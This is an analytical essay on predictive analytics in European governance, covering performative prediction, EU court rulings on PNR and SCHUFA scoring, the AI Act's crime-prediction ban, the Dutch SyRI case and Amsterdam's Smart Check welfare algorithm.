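Suppose 6 per cent of a bank's borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate. The bank charges higher rates to people with higher risk scores, which makes their loans harder to repay. Suppose the actual default rate is therefore 0.06 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the predicted rate. If the bank starts by predicting 6 per cent, 9 per cent will default. It retrains its model, predicts 9 per cent and sees 10.5 per cent. After more rounds, the prediction settles at 12 per cent, because 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.12 =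 0.12. The model now looks accurate, although half of the defaults are caused by the higher interest rates the bank charged because of its predictions.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this loop a general form. In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the model θ with the smallest average error on data from a fixed distribution *D*. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use, and write it *D*(θ). They call a model θ* performatively stable if

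θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ*),

where ℓ(*z*; θ) is the error of model θ on case *z*. In other words, no other model does better on the data that θ* has helped to produce. In the example, 12 per cent is the stable prediction. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the error function is well behaved. The factor of 0.5 is weak enough. With a factor of 1 or more, the predicted rate would keep rising until every borrower defaulted.

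A stable model may not have the smallest error the bank could achieve. If the bank predicted no defaults, it would charge everyone the lowest rate, and 6 per cent would default. The average squared error would be 0.06, compared with about 0.106 at the stable point. The bank would never discover this by retraining on its own records.

Later researchers studied who has enough influence to produce such effects. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour or data by changing its algorithm. A small bank would probably have little of this power, and an agency that supplies scores to most lenders would have much more. In *An Engine Not a Camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power in online search by rearranging results in volunteers' browsers.

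A 2013 police pilot in Chicago is a real but less clear-cut example. The police had a list of the 426 people with the highest estimated risk of involvement in gun violence, based on their links to homicide victims through past arrests. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016) by matching people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were nearly three times as likely to arrest them for a shooting.

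The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings. Arrests made this way can make a list look accurate, and they also enter the records police might use to draw up the next one. The study can't show how many of those arrested were guilty. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims in the year from March 2013 were on the list, so it could have protected very few of them.

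### What European law forbids

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union left the EU's PNR directive in force but interpreted it narrowly (case C-817/19). The directive lets authorities assess passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this requirement excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. Such systems are also opaque, which could keep people from learning why they were flagged and challenging the result.

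The court cited Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening were false positives. It insisted that a person review each case before authorities act against anyone. The share of false positives is much lower than in the example with 100 plotters, probably because the screening also covers other serious crimes and checks passengers against databases of wanted people.

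The SCHUFA case of 2023 (C-634/21) deals with the gap between a score and the decision that follows. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The court saw that this would leave her without protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It therefore treated an influential score as an automated decision in itself. EU data protection law forbids such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then there must be safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in, to contest the decision and to express one's point of view. This last right is the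 closest the law comes to Lazaro's wish that people be able to give their own account of themselves.

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans one kind of prediction. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The recitals give nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

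The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The ban also generally doesn't cover software that predicts where crime will happen, because such software doesn't assess individuals, although people who live in those places may still be stopped more often.

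## What vision of the future do Lazaro and Rizzi see in European policy?

European institutions restrict some predictive systems and promote many others. In 2020, for example, a European Commission document called data "a key raw material" for dealing with problems such as climate change, natural disasters and pandemics. Lazaro and Rizzi read statements like this as signs of a new sociotechnical imaginary.

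Lazaro and Rizzi take their definition of such a vision from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim. People must share the vision and perform it in public, and institutions must keep it stable. For example, a government's decades-long promise of energy independence through nuclear power would fit the definition well if a ministry funded the reactors and ceremonies marked their opening.

In the imaginary that Lazaro and Rizzi find in European policy, the future is "capricious and indomitable". In this view, people have to keep taming the future, and sometimes neutralise it, and constant prediction gives them back some control. Lazaro and Rizzi find it enigmatic that predictive analytics is spreading just when the future seems least governable. The timing is less puzzling if worried governments want more forecasts whether or not forecasts are improving.

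The sociologist Ulrich Beck described a "risk society", in which modern technology creates dangers too large and long-lasting for anyone to calculate or insure against. Predictive analytics is based on the opposite assumption, that everything is calculable. Lazaro and Rizzi suggest that the risk society is giving way to a "score society", a term from Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale.

But Beck's risks can't be calculated the way credit scores are. A bank can score borrowers because it has records of thousands of past loans, but nobody has a similar record of past cases for three degrees of global warming. A society could therefore score its members ever more closely and still be unable to calculate its largest risks.

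### Real-time prediction

In their article, Lazaro and Rizzi return to "real-time prediction", an expression Lazaro called crazy in his 2021 interview. They find it contradictory, because a system that only follows events as they happen isn't predicting them. They think the phrase unsettles five relations, which an invented flood-warning system can illustrate. In this example, sensors in a river report the water level every minute, and a model estimates the level three hours ahead.

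The first relation is between time and technology. The forecast on the screen seems immediate, so officials easily forget the months that engineers spent placing sensors, cleaning data and testing the model. Each new reading also takes time to process, so the system always lags a little behind the river.

Knowledge also starts to look like a guide to action. Officials can't decide from a flood forecast alone whether to evacuate a street or clear a blocked drain. They also need to know the cause, which a model built on correlations may not identify.

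Observers who act on a forecast become part of the system they are observing. If officials open a sluice because a model predicts that a street will flood, the street stays dry and the forecast looks wrong. The water they released may then flood a village downstream that the model had marked as safe.

The distinction between the virtual and the possible comes from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. The possible is an outcome that someone can already describe and that only has to happen, such as a water level of three metres. The virtual is a potential whose eventual form nobody has specified. For example, after a flood, residents might give up the riverside and turn it into a marsh, which the model can't forecast.

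Finally, predictive models assume that the future will resemble the past. A model trained on twenty years of flood data will make wrong predictions if a new car park upstream makes rain run off faster. The time horizon also shrinks, because officials who focus on the next three hours may stop asking whether anyone should build near the river in the next thirty years.

Most of these problems, though real, have little to do with real time. A credit model that a bank updates once a year also depends on old data and can change the behaviour it predicts. The phrase is less contradictory than Lazaro and Rizzi think, because "real-time" usually describes when a computer does its work. A weather service can use noon's readings at noon to forecast rain at three. Building a model is also different from running it, since a bank may need months to train its model but only a second to score an applicant.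 The remark Lazaro and Rizzi cite, that nobody can truly build a predictive model in real time, applies only to building.

They accept that the phrase makes sense in disaster response, where a system can guide rescuers as the disaster unfolds. They also mention "nowcasting", which means estimating something about the present that nobody has measured yet, such as this month's unemployment.

### How much do the documents show?

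Lazaro and Rizzi picked passages about the future from official documents to illustrate a theory they had assembled from other scholars' work. They say they haven't done a comprehensive analysis of European policy language. In the European passages they quote, "real-time" describes data, information, monitoring or the use of passenger records, but never a prediction. The passages therefore give little support for making "real-time prediction" the centre of the imaginary.

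In 2015, a group of foresight experts told the Commission that faster and more detailed modelling "does not guarantee better outcomes". Lazaro and Rizzi rightly quote this with approval, but it also shows that not everyone advising the Commission shared the vision.

Another Commission document from 2015 is more enthusiastic. According to *Predicting the past* (2023), it celebrates an "anticipatory intelligence" that would help political systems manage long-term challenges. This supports the claim that officials hope to control the future through prediction, but not the claim that they now look no further ahead than the next moment.

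Lazaro and Rizzi concede that the imaginary is "not quite institutionally stabilised", so by their own definition it is still forming. They don't measure who shares it, and the newest European document they quote dates from 2020. Later law offers mixed evidence for the imaginary, because the AI Act bans one kind of crime prediction and leaves many other kinds legal.

The vision may also be older than Lazaro and Rizzi suggest. *Governing Futures*, a chapter on how states manage expectations, connects the rise of predictive technologies with an ambition that states developed after the Second World War. If that is right, machine learning gives states a new way to pursue that ambition.

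### Can past data reach the new?

Lazaro and Rizzi want governments to keep other ways of anticipating the future alongside predictive analytics, including foresight, imagination and performance. For example, experts might work out several different futures, or a city might act out an emergency. Fiction can help too. *Datafictions or how measurements and predictive analytics rule imagined future worlds* discusses fifteen speculative stories about data-driven societies and recommends such fiction for examining which futures people consider plausible.

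Their best argument for this variety is that preparedness depends on imagining events nobody has forecast. A hospital that orders beds to match next week's forecast is adjusting to a number, but it can rehearse a power cut only if someone there has imagined one. If forecasts become the only basis for planning, such rehearsals may disappear.

Cicero's question about failures also applies to imagination. People remember the novel that described a disaster before it happened and forget the hundreds that predicted nothing correctly. Lazaro and Rizzi hope that different groups will contest and negotiate their visions, but they don't say what a government should do when a vivid scenario conflicts with a well-tested forecast.

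They also make the stronger claim that a future deduced from past data makes it impossible to grasp "the new, the abnormal or the spontaneous". Their evidence is MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), which reported that none of the tools had helped. Lazaro and Rizzi take this as a failure to capture the unexpected.

The details suggest a more ordinary failure. When COVID-19 reached Europe, hospitals in China already had four months of data, and developers hoped to train algorithms that would help doctors make decisions about patients. According to the summary of the article in Shostack + Friends Blog's *The COVID testbed and AI*, many developers used chest scans of children as examples of people without the disease, so their systems learned to recognise children. Another system learned to predict serious illness from whether a patient was lying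 down during the scan, because the sickest patients usually were.

Mistakes like these could ruin a tool for detecting a disease that doctors have known for a century. Some hospitals also used tools that nobody had tested properly. Because the virus was new, developers were short of time and good data, which probably made matters worse, but the example doesn't show that past data is useless for predicting anything new.

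Some forecasts can work for new events because they rely on knowledge of how things work. Suppose each person infected with a new virus infects 2.5 others on average. If people mix evenly and immunity is complete, the outbreak will shrink once more than 60 per cent of them are immune, because 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. Epidemiologists can work this out without records of how the outbreak ended, since they know how infections spread and can estimate that average from early cases. They couldn't have used the same formula to predict that the virus would appear, or how people would react to it.

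Producing something new is yet another skill. When a computer finds a new mathematical proof, a checker can test it at once. We have to wait to test a forecast of an unprecedented event, and one success is little evidence that the next forecast will be right.

### SyRI and the people it flagged

Lazaro and Rizzi also worry about people whose lives don't fit the dominant model of society. Some of these people are missing from the data, as marginalised groups often are from economic and health statistics, while others are in the data but look suspicious. Their main example of the second problem is SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud.

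Dutch agencies had agreed to cooperate on such checks in 2003. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they used water consumption to verify the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Parliament later passed the SyRI legislation without debate, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) recount in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*.

The law let agencies combine 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, education and health insurance. A foundation replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the records with a secret risk model. During the court case, the State explained that the model gave points for each warning sign, with more for rarer ones, and that anyone whose total reached a threshold became a potential hit. The foundation then restored the names, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided whom to report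 to the agencies.

The government published a few examples of warning signs, such as a sharp rise in someone's bank balance or owning several garages and vehicles. Suppose the first was worth five points, the second three, and the threshold was seven. A welfare recipient who had inherited some money and her father's garages would have become a potential hit. SyRI therefore treated the unusual as a reason for suspicion, whereas Lazaro and Rizzi's general claim would suggest that it failed to capture the abnormal.

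On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology for it. But the judges couldn't check how the risk model worked, because the state had kept it secret, saying that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had reported them, and an agency could use a report for up to 20 months. The court also found it hard to think of any personal data that SyRI could not use, and objected that no independent body reviewed a project before it began.

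The ruling was narrower than its reputation. The court left in force the general rule that lets agencies share data and said risk profiles aren't unlawful in themselves. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that its immediate effects were limited. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, the responsible state secretary decided not to appeal but still intended to explore risk models in social security.

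Lazaro and Rizzi's complaint that the court paid little attention to discrimination and the stigma attached to poor people is only partly fair. The judges noted that the State had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and they saw a risk of biased links based on low income or an immigrant background. Because the risk model was secret, they couldn't tell whether the safeguards were enough, and they counted this against the SyRI legislation. They did not rule on whether choosing only poor districts was itself discriminatory. The complaint is stronger on this point, because officials chose the districts before the algorithm ran, and disclosing the risk model wouldn't have changed their choice.

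SyRI is an awkward example of governing the future. The government said SyRI was "emphatically not a tool to predict" whether someone could commit an offence, and only compared existing records to find discrepancies. The court couldn't verify this. If it was true, SyRI estimated something unknown about the present, as a test for a disease does.

SyRI also seems to have worked badly. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* says that municipalities requested five projects and completed only two. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, cites a newspaper's 2019 finding that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster.

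### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid SyRI's mistakes. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, and disclosed how it worked. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose scores are easy to explain.

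Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
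| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the four measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The fourth was worse for Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the second row. The figures imply that officials had labelled about 47 per cent of the Dutch and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data as needing investigation, though the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If the city had brought the second row to 15 per cent for both groups, the model would still have flagged about 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed none. A city can choose which of these inequalities matters most, but it usually can't remove them all.

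The city changed how much weight the training gave to Western and non-Western applicants. This removed most of the gap but made the model less fair to full-time parents. In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The sample was small for comparing groups, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

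The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports traces the extra flags to the training data, in which more than half of the past cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Even a modest difference between the applicants and the people in the training data was enough to mislead the model.

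In November 2023 the city ended the pilot, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Because the city had been open about Smart Check, both it and outside reporters could see that the system was neither fair nor accurate. SyRI's secrecy had prevented that kind of scrutiny.

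The trial also gives some evidence on who shares the vision. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but officials went ahead. They may have misjudged how recipients felt. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, people who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when rewarded for accuracy.

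Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. These people don't appear in fraud investigations. Such an algorithm would also make mistakes, but they would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.
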